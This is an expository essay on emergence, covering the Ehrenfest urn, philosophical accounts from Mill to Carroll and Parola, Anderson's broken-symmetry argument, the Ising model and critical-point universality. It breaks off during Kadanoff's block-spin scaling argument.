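# Emergent behaviour in collections of simple components, from "more is different" to coordination in learned systems

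## What it means for behaviour to emerge

Emergence occurs when a system of many parts has properties or behaviour that none of the parts has alone. Water is wet, for example, although a single water molecule is not. Graphite and diamond are both made of carbon atoms, but graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, because the atoms interact differently. These examples come from McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology and computer science. McKenzie defines emergence as this novelty. Other writers have added order, universality, unpredictability, irreducibility or self-organisation to the definition, but according to McKenzie nobody has established that any of these is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either, and Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) describes "a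 bewildering variety of accounts".

### Two boxes of balls

A toy model with N numbered balls divided between two boxes illustrates the basic terms. At each step, one of the numbers is drawn at random and the ball with that number moves to the other box. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest proposed the model in 1907, according to *On an urn problem of Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest*, to clear up a puzzle in Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases. The puzzle is that a gas released into a room spreads out and never seems to gather again, even though the mechanics of its molecules implies that every arrangement must eventually recur, at least approximately.

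The balls are the system's components. Each changes its state (left or right) by a local rule, which uses only the component's own state and the states of a few others near it or connected to it. The rule here is fixed, meaning that somebody wrote it down in advance; rules found by evolution, search or training are learned. A microstate is the full list of the components' states (ball 1 left, ball 2 right, and so on). For 100 balls there are 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, about 10³⁰. A macrostate summarises the list in a few quantities, here just the number n of balls on the left, which has 101 possible values. Coarse-graining is the mapping from microstates to macrostates, and it is many-to-one.

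The next ball comes from the left with probability n/N, and n then falls by one. With probability (N − n)/N it comes from the right, and n rises by one. The expected next number is therefore

n + (N − n)/N − n/N = n + 1 − 2n/N.

For N = 100 balls with n = 80 on the left, the expected number on the left after one step is 79.4, whichever 80 they are. The count therefore follows a law that can be applied without knowing which balls are on which side. The expected excess over an even split shrinks by a fraction 2/N at each step, 2% for 100 balls, so it halves about every 34 steps. Narita notes, crediting the mathematician Mark Kac, that this has the form of Newton's law of cooling. The model also resolves Boltzmann's puzzle. If all 100 balls start on the left, the count gets close to 50 within a few hundred steps, while all the balls return to the left on average once in 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

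The balls move at random, whereas the molecules of a classical gas follow deterministic paths, but this difference matters less than it seems. *The Ehrenfest urn revisited* points out that an observer who knows only how many particles are in each region will see those numbers vary at random, even when the particles move deterministically.

Many summaries are less useful for prediction than n, the number of balls on the left. One such summary records only whether more than half of the 100 balls are on the left. At n = 80 this answer cannot change at the next step, but at n = 51 it changes with probability 0.51. The summary has no law of its own, because the present answer alone is not enough to work out how likely it is to change.

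In this model, however, no ball responds to any other. The total behaves lawfully because it pools many independent moves, which is aggregation and needs no interaction. A small change to the rule adds interaction. With probability q, a coin toss now decides which box the drawn ball goes into. Otherwise, three more balls are chosen at random, and the first ball goes into whichever box holds most of those three. Suppose the left box holds slightly more than half of the balls, a fraction ½ + x. Most of a random three lie on the left with probability about ½ + 1.5x, so the drawn ball goes into the left box with probability about ½ + 1.5(1 − q)x. It came out of the left box with probability ½ + x, so the excess grows if 1.5(1 − q) > 1, or q < ⅓. With many balls and q = 0.1, about 94% of them end up in one box, while with q = 0.5 the boxes even out.

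The difference between the boxes, divided by N, is an order parameter, which is zero when the components are disordered and non-zero when they are ordered. The probability q is a control parameter, meaning that changing it moves the system from one kind of behaviour to another. The change at q = 1/3 becomes sharp only as the number of balls grows without limit, and physicists call such a change a phase transition.

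### Mill, Lewes and Broad

The philosophy of emergence began with the question of when a whole is merely the sum of its parts. John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) answered it by distinguishing two kinds of causal law. When one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. In the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill treats this as the general case, in which the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. Chemical combination is an exception. Water shows none of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the taste of acetic acid plus the taste of lead. Mill called the laws that govern such cases heteropathic. Many of the laws that govern the separate parts still hold in these cases, since a compound weighs exactly what its elements weigh.

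Mill also used the distinction to explain why mechanics was a deductive science and chemistry was not, though he hoped that chemists would one day find the laws by which a compound's properties depend on those of its elements. The copying balls show that collective behaviour can be deduced even when it is not the sum of what each component would do alone, since the threshold of one third follows from the rule in a few lines of algebra.

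George Henry Lewes first used the word "emergence" for the philosophical position in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lewes meant a relation between the properties of a thing and the properties of its parts, which bore on whether one science reduces to another. C. D. Broad then gave the position its most developed form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Biologists of the time were divided between mechanists, who held that physics and chemistry govern life entirely, and vitalists, who posited a directing principle inside the organism. Broad rejected both views. He held that a whole contains nothing besides its parts, and that the same parts in the same arrangement always yield the same properties, but that those properties "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge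 of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. In his account, a "trans-ordinal law" connects one level with the next, and investigators can discover it only by observing an actual case. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Broad's example of a mathematical archangel, who would know everything about the lower level and still could not predict what would emerge from it.

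The emergentists soon lost their best example, chemical compounds. Quantum mechanics took shape in the same years, and in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London derived the bond between two hydrogen atoms from the behaviour of their electrons and nuclei. Emergentism became less popular soon after Broad wrote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry as the most notable causes. Broad's definition survived, because a definition does not settle which properties satisfy it, but the kind of evidence people had offered for emergence became weaker. If nobody can deduce a property today, it may be emergent in Broad's sense, or the deduction may just be hard. Shalizi (2025), in the online notebook *Emergent Properties*, concludes more generally that one can at best say a property *may* be emergent in this sense, since attempts to deduce it have so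 far failed.

### Weak and strong emergence

Interest in emergence revived in the 1970s with the study of non-linear complex systems. The physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972) appeared near the start of that work. Writers have since distinguished two meanings of the word.

Strong emergence is close to what Broad had in mind. By David Chalmers's 2006 definition, quoted by Closer To Truth, a high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent when it arises from a low-level domain but truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths in that domain. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are merely unexpected given the principles of the lower level. People who use "emergence" for both ideas easily misunderstand each other. In *Varieties of Emergence*, written for a workshop in Granada, Chalmers found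 the workshop's papers about evenly divided between the two.

Whether behaviour is unexpected depends on the observer. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines emergence without reference to an observer. A macrostate is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule of the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step after step. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. A five-cell pattern known as the R pentomino grows irregularly, throwing off debris, and settles down after 1,103 steps inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to learn this is to run the pattern. Bedau insists that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

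The control parameter in his second example is a mutation rate. In a model by Norman Packard, simulated agents search for resources using strategies encoded in their genes, which mutate when the agents reproduce. When the mutation rate is well below about one in a thousand, the whole population tends to get stuck on one strategy. When it is well above one in a hundred, the gene pool is disordered and keeps changing. Bedau and colleagues then gave each agent another gene that set its own mutation rate. Natural selection drove the rates down into the range between these extremes, although no line of the program sets the rate for the population as a whole. When they scrambled every agent's strategy genes at step 333,333, the average mutation rate rose sharply, the population improved again, and the rate fell back.

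By Bedau's standard the two-box total is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives its expected value at any later step. That standard seems too strict for general use. If a mathematician found a shortcut for deriving a behaviour thought to be emergent, the shortcut would show that it had never been emergent. Bedau allows in a footnote that the condition could be looser, for instance where a derivation without simulation exists but takes more steps than any human could grasp. It is more practical to let weak emergence cover all behaviour of the whole that follows from the parts and their rules, even if the only way to derive it is to work through every step, and to treat the need for simulation as a further fact about some cases.

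Bedau has two objections to strong emergence. The first is that a power which depends on the parts but does not come from anything they do is "uncomfortably like magic". The second is that its philosophical defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, by then some 25 years old, and Bedau saw no working research programme behind them. The second objection is more useful because it can be checked again at any time.

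### Coarse-graining and the passage of time

Neither definition explains what makes one summary of a system better than another. Carroll and Parola (2024) build their account on that question in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*. They consider a detailed theory and a coarse theory, each with its own states and law of change, and a mapping from the first to the second. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one if evolving the detailed state and then coarse-graining it gives the same result as coarse-graining it first and then evolving it under the coarse law. If the laws are probabilistic, both procedures must give the same probabilities.

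The ball count passes this test. For example, from any arrangement with 80 balls on the left, moving one ball and then counting gives 79 with probability 0.8 and 81 with probability 0.2, the same probabilities as the law for n gives. A description that records only whether more than half the balls are on the left fails. Carroll and Parola accept approximate agreement over a limited range, because most theories of large systems achieve no more than that. They then sort cases by how the mapping treats the parts.

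| Type | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The detailed theory need not divide into parts | Classical motion from a quantum wave function |
| 1a, local and direct | Each large part consists of particular small parts, and a short formula gives the mapping | The Earth's orbit, from its centre of mass |
| 1b, local and incompressible | As in 1a, but the mapping needs something near an explicit list | Moving patterns in the Game of Life |
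| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale entities or interactions depend on scattered small parts | A treaty between states |
| 3, augmented | The coarse theory has extra variables that the detailed state does not fix | No established case |

Types 0, 1 and 2 are all forms of weak emergence. Carroll and Parola separate 1a from 1b by the length of the shortest program that carries out the mapping, rather than by surprise. They concede that this distinction is a matter of degree and that nobody can compute the length in general. Their example of 1b, the glider, is also doubtful. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and a small program can find every glider on the board using a short, complete list of its phases and directions.

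Type 3 is Carroll and Parola's attempt to make sense of strong emergence, which faces a dilemma. A theory that correctly describes how electrons behave makes predictions about the electrons in a brain. If those predictions are right, a new kind of law has nothing to add, and if they are wrong, so is the theory. Type 3 avoids this by supposing that the extra variables have no effect when only a few particles interact, as in most physics experiments, but begin to matter in certain large arrangements. The same microstate could then correspond to several different macrostates. Carroll and Parola show what defenders of strong emergence would have to specify, but they find no reason in known physics to believe it of fundamental particles, and many reasons to doubt it.

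### Does the word explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, argues in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that the noun "emergence" is mostly a way to stop asking questions. It is commonly defined as high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. He observes that this definition fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent tells us only that it is not a quark. In his view, someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions. He accepts the verb, as in "X emerges from Y", when Y is a specific model with moving parts. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

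Many readers replied that they had never taken the word "emergent" for an explanation. It narrows down the kinds of explanation that could apply. For example, a traffic jam can form on an open road when each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front. Calling that jam emergent rules out a cause in one place, such as a crash.

*Emergence Spirals*, an essay posted on LessWrong 18 years after Yudkowsky's, argues that he rejected a good concept because some people use it loosely. Eyes, for example, evolved independently in more than 20 species and share a function rather than a type of cell, so describing them only in terms of cells would miss what they have in common. The comments on the essay are sharper than the essay itself. One commenter says Yudkowsky conflated weak and strong emergence, when his complaints apply only to the strong kind. Another accuses him of criticising confused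 proponents and ignoring the leading ones. A third searched for "the power of emergence" and found several writers on the first page of results, including one in a respectable academic text, who credited emergence itself with powers, so people do make the mistake Yudkowsky criticised. The same commenter objects that the essay defends the word by giving it a new meaning, a cycle of disturbance and new equilibrium, which doesn't answer the original criticism.

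Yudkowsky is right that the bare definition covers everything above the level of quarks, but his critics are right that better definitions exist. Most ways of throwing information away would fail Carroll and Parola's test. Under Shalizi's definition, a set of variables emerges from a more detailed set if it is a function of the detailed set and can be predicted more efficiently, with efficiency measured by information theory. Shalizi proved that the thermodynamics of a simple gas meets this condition. Both tests exclude some cases, so they avoid Yudkowsky's objection. However, neither requires the components to interact, and the original two-box count satisfies Carroll and Parola's test without any interaction.

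A claim of emergence needs to specify the parts, the rule they follow, the macrostate, and the mechanism that leads from the rule to the macrostate. For the copying balls, the rule is to join the majority of three with probability 1 − q and otherwise to toss a coin, and the macrostate is the difference between the boxes. The mechanism is that following a majority of three increases a small excess by half, which more than offsets the effect of the coin tosses when q is below one third. When q is 1, only the coin tosses remain and the excess disappears, which shows that the interaction produced it.

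## Broken symmetry: Anderson's argument and the magnet

The rule for the copying balls treats the two boxes alike, but when q is small, nearly all the balls end up in one box. Physicists call it broken symmetry when a system settles into a state that lacks a symmetry of the rules its parts follow. Philip Anderson, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued in a 1967 lecture that broken symmetry helps explain why large collections of simple things behave in new ways. *Science* published an expanded version of the lecture as *More Is Different* (1972).

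### Reduction without reconstruction

Anderson begins by accepting reductionism, the hypothesis that the same basic laws govern all matter, including living bodies and minds. He opposes a conclusion that people draw from it, that only the scientists who look for those laws do fundamental work. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which seeks the laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena using known laws. Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist cite this division at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The speaker urged the participants to accept that there were few or no such problems.

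According to Anderson, the conclusion also depends on a "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knew the basic laws could reconstruct the universe from them. Reductionism does not imply this. Scientists may be able to trace an observed behaviour back to the basic laws and still be unable to derive it from those laws alone. Anderson ranks the sciences from particle physics at the bottom, through the physics of many interacting particles, chemistry, molecular biology and so on, up to the social sciences. The things each science studies obey the laws of the science below, but he holds that each science needs new concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the laws of the science below.

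Anderson's best historical evidence is superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some metals at low temperature. Physicists had all the basic laws needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. The delay shows only that the derivation was hard to find, and Anderson never claims it shows that none existed.

The word "emergence" does not appear in the article. Anderson took it up later, and in *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991) he calls the article an early manifesto and explains to his fellow physicists what an "emergent property" is. Michael Polanyi had already put forward ideas similar to the article's picture of layered sciences, as McKenzie points out in a blog post, *Polanyi and Emergence before "More is Different"* (2016).

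### From ammonia to crystals

Anderson's argument about symmetry starts with a puzzle from his student days. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a negatively charged nitrogen at the top and three positively charged hydrogens at the base, so it should have an electric dipole moment, a separation of positive from negative charge along an axis. But Anderson was also learning that nothing in a stationary state, one that does not change with time, can have a dipole moment, because the laws of physics are the same for left and right.

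The ammonia pyramid is not a stationary state. The nitrogen atom tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. The stationary state is an equal quantum superposition of the pyramid and its inverse, in which the two dipoles cancel. An asymmetrical state can nearly always turn into its mirror image through some quantum process, so only a symmetrical combination of the two can be stationary.

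Anderson then moves to bigger systems. Phosphine has a phosphorus atom in place of the nitrogen and is twice as heavy as ammonia. He puts its rate of inversion at a tenth of ammonia's, which is much too high, since phosphine has a far higher energy barrier. Nobody had measured any inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, which has fluorine in place of hydrogen, although in theory it must occur. Sugar has about 40 atoms, and a sugar molecule never turns into its mirror image at ordinary temperatures. Living things make sugar of only one handedness. A chemist who makes it from simple ingredients near thermal equilibrium gets both kinds in equal numbers. The symmetry therefore still holds on average over many molecules, and Anderson describes the symmetry laws as "not repealed, but broken".

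Crystals break symmetry without help from living things. A ferroelectric crystal has a net dipole moment because its energy is lowest when it has one. The state with the opposite dipole moment has the same energy, and an electric field can switch the crystal between the two. Without a field, neither heat nor tunnelling would reverse the dipole moment within the age of the universe.

This series mixes two effects. The heavier molecules invert slowly because heavy atoms have difficulty crossing a high barrier, which has little to do with cooperation among many components. In the crystal, however, the units hold one another in place, and this is the collective effect the argument depends on. Anderson uses it to derive the rigidity of solids. Because the atoms keep fixed positions relative to one another, a push on one end moves the whole body. He describes superconductivity as a similar kind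 of rigidity. At the end of the article, he extends the idea to DNA and biological rhythms, which he acknowledges is speculation. He also warns that there may be no useful parallel between many-body physics and human culture.

Readers disagree about which kind of emergence Anderson describes. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) cites him against reductionism, partly on the ground that he admits a contradiction between quantum mechanics and the asymmetrical shapes of molecules. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) counts him as a supporter of weak emergence because he fully accepts reductionism. Anderson's own article supports the second reading. He does write that in large systems the microscopic symmetries and equations of motion are "in a sense violated", but he adds on the same page that no system really violates the symmetry of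 space and time. Ammonia's pyramidal shape is consistent with the laws of quantum mechanics, since they rule out a dipole only in a state that does not change. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) reports that many philosophers think Anderson confused the limits of what people can derive with a division in nature itself. His explicit claims are mostly about derivation, though his talk of "entirely new laws" at each level gives some grounds for this criticism.

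### The Ising model

The standard model of a magnet shows the mechanism with nothing else in the way. The Ising model is a lattice with a spin at each site, a small magnet that points either up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). The energy of a microstate is

H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where J is a positive constant and the sum runs over all pairs of nearest neighbours. A pair that agrees contributes −J and a pair that disagrees contributes +J, so each disagreement costs 2J. If every spin turns over at once, every product sᵢsⱼ stays the same. The energy is therefore symmetrical between up and down. The order parameter is the magnetisation m, the average of all the spins, and the control parameter is the temperature T.

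Heat disrupts alignment. The probability of a microstate at temperature T is proportional to e^(−H/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. On a square lattice, flipping one spin in an aligned region leaves it pointing opposite to its four neighbours and raises the energy by 8J. At kT = 2J the microstate with the flipped spin is only 0.018 times as probable as the one without it, but at kT = 8J the factor is 0.37. There are two fully aligned microstates, and an enormous number in which about half the spins point each way. The energy increase from disagreement keeps the magnet aligned at low temperature, but it matters little at high temperature, where the magnet is disordered because disordered microstates are so much more numerous.

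A simple local rule produces these probabilities. At each step, one spin is chosen at random and its neighbours' values are summed to give S. The spin is then set to up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2JS/kT)), and otherwise to down. With three neighbours up and one down at kT = 2J, for example, the spin points up with probability 0.88. The rule closely resembles the one for the copying balls, in which a ball usually joined the majority of three others and was sometimes set by a coin toss.

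The mean-field approximation replaces each neighbour by the average spin. A spin with z neighbours then has S = zm, and its own average, the probability of up minus the probability of down, is tanh(zJm/kT). Since all the spins are alike, this average must itself equal m. Hence

m = tanh(m Tc/T), with Tc = zJ/k.

At T = 0.8 Tc, the equation becomes m = tanh(1.25m). Putting 0.1 into the right-hand side gives 0.124. Repeating this with each result gives 0.154, then 0.190, and the values keep rising until they settle at about 0.71. Starting from −0.1 leads to −0.71. Zero also solves the equation, but any slight excess in either direction grows. Above Tc, the excess shrinks. At T = 1.25 Tc, each pass multiplies m by 0.8 or less, and the only solution is m = 0. For small m, the multiplier is Tc/T, which plays the same role here as 1.5(1 − q) did for the balls.

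The approximation ignores the fact that neighbouring spins tend to fluctuate together. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly with no field applied, one of the most celebrated calculations in statistical physics. On the square lattice the critical temperature is Tc = 2J/[k ln(1 + √2)], or about 2.269 J/k. Onsager later announced a formula for the magnetisation below that temperature, and C. N. Yang published a proof in 1952:

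m = ±[1 − sinh⁻⁴(2J/kT)]^(1/8).

| | Mean-field approximation | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature, square lattice | 4 J/k | 2.269 J/k |
| Size of m at 0.8 of that temperature | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Growth of m just below Tc | (Tc − T)^(1/2) | (Tc − T)^(1/8) |
| Critical temperature, one-dimensional chain | 2 J/k | None above zero |

The last row is the worst failure. In a chain, a boundary between an up stretch and a down stretch adds energy 2J, however long the stretches are. A long chain has so many places for boundaries that heat always creates some, and they destroy the order. On a square lattice, the boundary of an island of down spins must surround the island, and a boundary of length L adds energy 2JL. Rudolf Peierls used this to show that the lattice can stay ordered. A boundary has at most three ways to continue at each step, so there are at most about 3^L shapes of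 length L starting from a given point. Their combined weight is at most (3e^(−2J/kT))^L, which falls quickly with L if the temperature is low enough. Large islands are then rare and the majority persists. Interaction is necessary for the magnet's order, since with J = 0 each spin points up or down at random, but it is not sufficient, because the order also depends on how the spins are connected.

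### Why a magnet stays magnetised

Strictly speaking, no finite Ising magnet has a net magnetisation, m, at equilibrium. Every microstate has the same probability as the one with all its spins flipped, so the average of m is zero at any temperature and any size. Yet real magnets point one way. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems* (Fraser, 2016) explains how both statements can be true. On a large lattice below the critical temperature, the probability distribution of m has two sharp peaks, at +a and −a, and very little in between. The magnet is almost always near one peak or the other, even though the average of m is zero.

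To get from one hump to the other, the magnet has to pass through states in which a wall divides an up region from a down region. On a square lattice of N spins, a wall across the whole lattice is at least √N spins long, and its energy grows in proportion to its length. Such states are exponentially improbable, so the typical waiting time for a reversal grows roughly as e^(c√N), where the constant c depends on temperature. Suppose c = 1 and each step takes 10⁻¹² seconds. A lattice of 10 by 10 spins then reverses after about 20 billionths of a second. A lattice of 100 by 100 takes about 10³¹ seconds, whereas the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. In three dimensions the wall is a surface, and the waiting time grows even faster with N.

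Fraser gives a second explanation, due to Klaas Landsman. Real magnets are never completely free of outside influences, and a large magnet is extremely sensitive to them. If a stray field lowers the energy of each up spin by h and raises that of each down spin by h, the up hump becomes more probable than the down hump by a factor of e^(2aNh/kT). With 10²⁰ spins, a = 0.95 and h equal to 10⁻¹⁹ of kT, that factor is about 180 million. Either explanation is enough for a classical magnet. Asymmetrical states of a large quantum magnet also last a very long time, but Fraser says it is still not entirely clear how the magnet gets into one.

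### Do explanations still point downwards?

Anderson's main critic was Steven Weinberg, a particle physicist. "More Is Different" names Weisskopf, although *Appearing Out of Nowhere* presents it as a reply to Weinberg. Anderson and Weinberg's best-known clash came later, over funding for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator 53 miles around that the US government wanted to build in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Weinberg testified for it in Congress, and Anderson against it.

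In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, Weinberg (1987) concedes that he expects thermodynamics to survive as a separate science. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. He cites the title "More Is Different" as a neat summary of how new concepts emerge, and grants that solid-state physicists probably know all the particle physics they need.

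Weinberg defends a claim about nature rather than about how scientists should work. An explanation of why a generalisation is true consists partly of particular circumstances and partly of other generalisations, as when Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Weinberg pictures each explanation as an arrow and maintains that all the arrows, followed back far enough, lead to the physics of the very small. He grants that nobody could have understood phase transitions without new ideas, but argues that real materials still undergo them because of the properties of their particles. In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, he likewise argued that forecasters may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but that no law of weather is logically independent of physics.

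The weak point is the phrase "in principle". Weinberg says that chemists could calculate the behaviour of DNA from quantum mechanics if they had a big enough computer, but in 1987 nobody even had a method for calculating the energy levels of an iron nucleus from the theory of quarks. Most physicists believed that the theory explained these levels in principle, and Weinberg admits he is not sure what this means.

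Anderson replied in *Facing Up* (2002), a review of Weinberg's book of the same name. He wrote that he agreed with 99% of Weinberg's opinions but thought the structure of science was "more web than tree". Broken symmetry, irreversibility and adaptive evolution connect distant sciences, and they need not depend on the details of the underlying particles.

The magnet supports both Weinberg and Anderson, on different questions. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C, rather than at some other temperature, because of how strongly neighbouring spins interact. That strength follows from the quantum mechanics of electrons, so this arrow of explanation points downwards, as Weinberg says. A threshold exists at all because each component tends to join its neighbours, and below a certain level of noise this makes a small majority grow. The same explanation holds for the balls, whatever they are made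 of. Weinberg could fairly respond that this is mathematics, and that only the particles determine whether a given material meets its conditions. But somebody who knew everything about electrons would still have to discover the mathematics, which was Anderson's point about reconstruction. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* summarises Anderson's position as the view that things at one level obey the laws of the level below but are not "conceptually consequent" from it.

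### Infinitely many parts

Anderson also wrote that considering the limit in which the number of parts N goes to infinity, where phase transitions become mathematically sharp, is essential and not just convenient for understanding large systems. Real magnets have finitely many atoms, so their equilibrium properties come from a finite sum of terms of the form e^(−H/kT). Each term varies smoothly with temperature, so the sum does too. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, quotes the physicist Leo Kadanoff, who concluded that no phase transition occurs in a finite system, although the water in a kettle is a finite system and does boil.

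The philosopher Robert Batterman accepts that the infinite limit is indispensable. As Fraser reports his view, the jumps in the mathematics of the limit correspond to real physical discontinuities, which no finite model can represent. If this were right, a theory of finitely many atoms would leave something out, and phase transitions would be a good candidate for a failure of reduction.

Jeremy Butterfield, whose *Less is Different* (2011) turns Anderson's title round, argues that emergence and reduction are compatible and that the new behaviour already appears before the limit. The magnet illustrates this. Below the critical temperature, a small field that favours up spins gives an average magnetisation of roughly

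a tanh(aNh/kT),

which follows from the relative probabilities of the two humps. As h passes from negative to positive, this runs smoothly from −a to +a. With 100 spins the change takes place while h moves through about a hundredth of kT, and with 10²⁰ spins through about 10⁻²⁰ of kT. No instrument could distinguish the second curve from a jump.

Norton also distinguishes two things that people call "the limit". One is the value that a property approaches as systems grow, and the other is a property of an actually infinite system. These can differ. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the infinitely long shape is a cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Norton also shows that an endless row of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, violating the conservation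 of energy, which no finite row can do. He concludes that physicists need only the limiting values, as approximations to large finite systems. A real discontinuity would in fact refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

Broken symmetry is a harder case for this approach than boiling. With no field, the average magnetisation is exactly zero at every finite size, so it does not approach 0.95 as the magnet grows. Fraser therefore compares the infinite magnet with how a finite magnet behaves over any period that people could observe, instead of with its average over all time. The infinite magnet stays magnetised up or down for ever, and a large finite one does so for longer than anyone can wait.

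Butterfield and Nazim Bouatta add, in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011), that most systems have no well-defined infinite limit and that some physicists have worked out theories of phase transitions without one. Both facts count against Batterman. An example in Anderson's own article also fits Butterfield's view better than Batterman's. A small atomic nucleus has no strictly definable shape, but physicists came to recognise some nuclei as football-shaped because their spectra imperfectly resemble that of a large rotating football.

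Norton's *Infinite Idealizations* (2012) attributes part of the disagreement to the word "level", since a change of level can mean going from molecules to thermodynamics or from few components to many. Nobody can find the magnet's threshold by studying three spins, but Onsager found it by applying the ordinary statistical mechanics of spins to a great many of them, which is a successful reduction. Butterfield and Norton therefore have the stronger argument about the magnet. Batterman's remaining case rests on renormalization, the method physicists use to explain why very different materials behave alike near their critical points. He argues that this explanation requires the infinite limit, while Norton replies that each step of the method relates one finite system to another with fewer parts.

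## Why small-scale detail drops out

Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature, Tc, of about 31 °C. Below Tc it can separate into a liquid and a vapour, whose densities converge as the temperature rises and become equal at Tc. A magnet's magnetisation vanishes in a similar way. In 1895 Pierre Curie was struck by how closely a plot of nickel's magnetisation against temperature resembled the density curves of carbon dioxide, as Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers recount in *Critical-point universality and fluids* (1977).

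Later experiments made the comparison exact. Just below Tc, the difference in density between liquid and vapour is proportional to (Tc − T)^β, and so is the order parameter of a magnet. The power β is called a critical exponent. If β is 0.326, bringing the temperature ten times closer to Tc roughly halves both quantities. The response to a small disturbance, such as the compressibility of a fluid or the effect of a weak field on a magnet, grows as |T − Tc|^(−γ), where γ is another critical exponent. The correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations tend to go together, grows as |T − Tc|^(−ν).

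| | β | γ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field approximation, any dimension | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ising model, two dimensions (exact) | 0.125 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Layered magnet Rb₂CoF₄ (measured) | 0.119 | | |
| Ising model, three dimensions (calculated) | 0.3264 | 1.2371 | 0.62997 |
| Xenon, carbon dioxide, sulphur hexafluoride (measured) | 0.321–0.328 | 1.23–1.28 | |
| Uniaxial magnets, three dimensions (measured) | 0.315–0.34 | 1.14–1.25 | 0.64 |

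In a uniaxial magnet, the crystal makes the spins point along a single line, as in the Ising model. The measurements on three-dimensional magnets come from Pelissetto and Vicari's survey, *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (2002), and the value for Rb₂CoF₄, whose layers barely interact, comes from *Universal Window for Two Dimensional Critical Exponents* (2008). Many of these magnets are antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions and the order parameter measures the strength of that alternating pattern. Lipid membranes that separate into two liquids are two-dimensional fluids, and they belong to the same class as the two-dimensional Ising model, according to Ko and Chen's *Correlation between the In-Plane Critical Behavior and Out-of-Plane Interaction* (2022).

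For most of the twentieth century, fluids did not seem to fit, because experiments kept giving a β of about 0.35. Near its critical point a fluid is so compressible that its own weight squeezes it, and only a thin layer has the critical density. Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover solved this problem by shining light through the fluid and using the interference pattern to calculate the density at each height. A thermostat kept the temperature steady to 20 millionths of a degree. They could then measure much closer to Tc, and found β values of 0.321 to 0.328. Deliberately contaminating a sample did not change the result.

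Some measurements still disagree. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists several liquid mixtures with β close to 0.325, but one pair of liquids has 0.289, with a stated error of only 0.006. Values for layered magnets reach 0.17, well above the theoretical 0.125. In some of these magnets the spins are only weakly tied to one axis, so the magnet behaves like the Ising model only near the transition. *Spin Correlations in the Two-Dimensional Spin-5/2 Heisenberg Antiferromagnet Rb2MnF4* puts the width of this temperature range at about 20% of the transition temperature for two such materials.

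Physicists call the agreement between different materials universality, and they call a group of systems with the same exponents a universality class. When forces are short-ranged, the class depends on the number of dimensions and on the number of directions in which the order parameter can point. In three dimensions, β is about 0.35 for spins that can turn only within a plane and about 0.37 for spins that can point in any direction. Nickel's spins are almost free to point in any direction, so Curie's magnet is not in the same class as carbon dioxide.

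### Kadanoff's blocks

Near the critical point, the correlation length becomes much longer than the range of the forces between components. In a fluid, density fluctuations grow large enough to scatter light, and the fluid turns milky. Leo Kadanoff argued in 1966 that it should then be possible to describe an Ising magnet on a coarser scale without changing its critical behaviour. To do this, we divide the lattice into blocks L spins wide and replace each block with one spin, for instance one that points the same way as most of the spins in the block. We then shrink the lattice by a factor of L, so that neighbouring block spins are one unit apart.

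The new magnet resembles the old one, but its correlation length in the new units is L times shorter, so it is further from its critical point. Let t be the relative distance from the critical point, (T − Tc)/Tc, and suppose that blocking multiplies t by L^y. The correlation length ξ then satisfies

ξ(t) = L ξ(L^y t).

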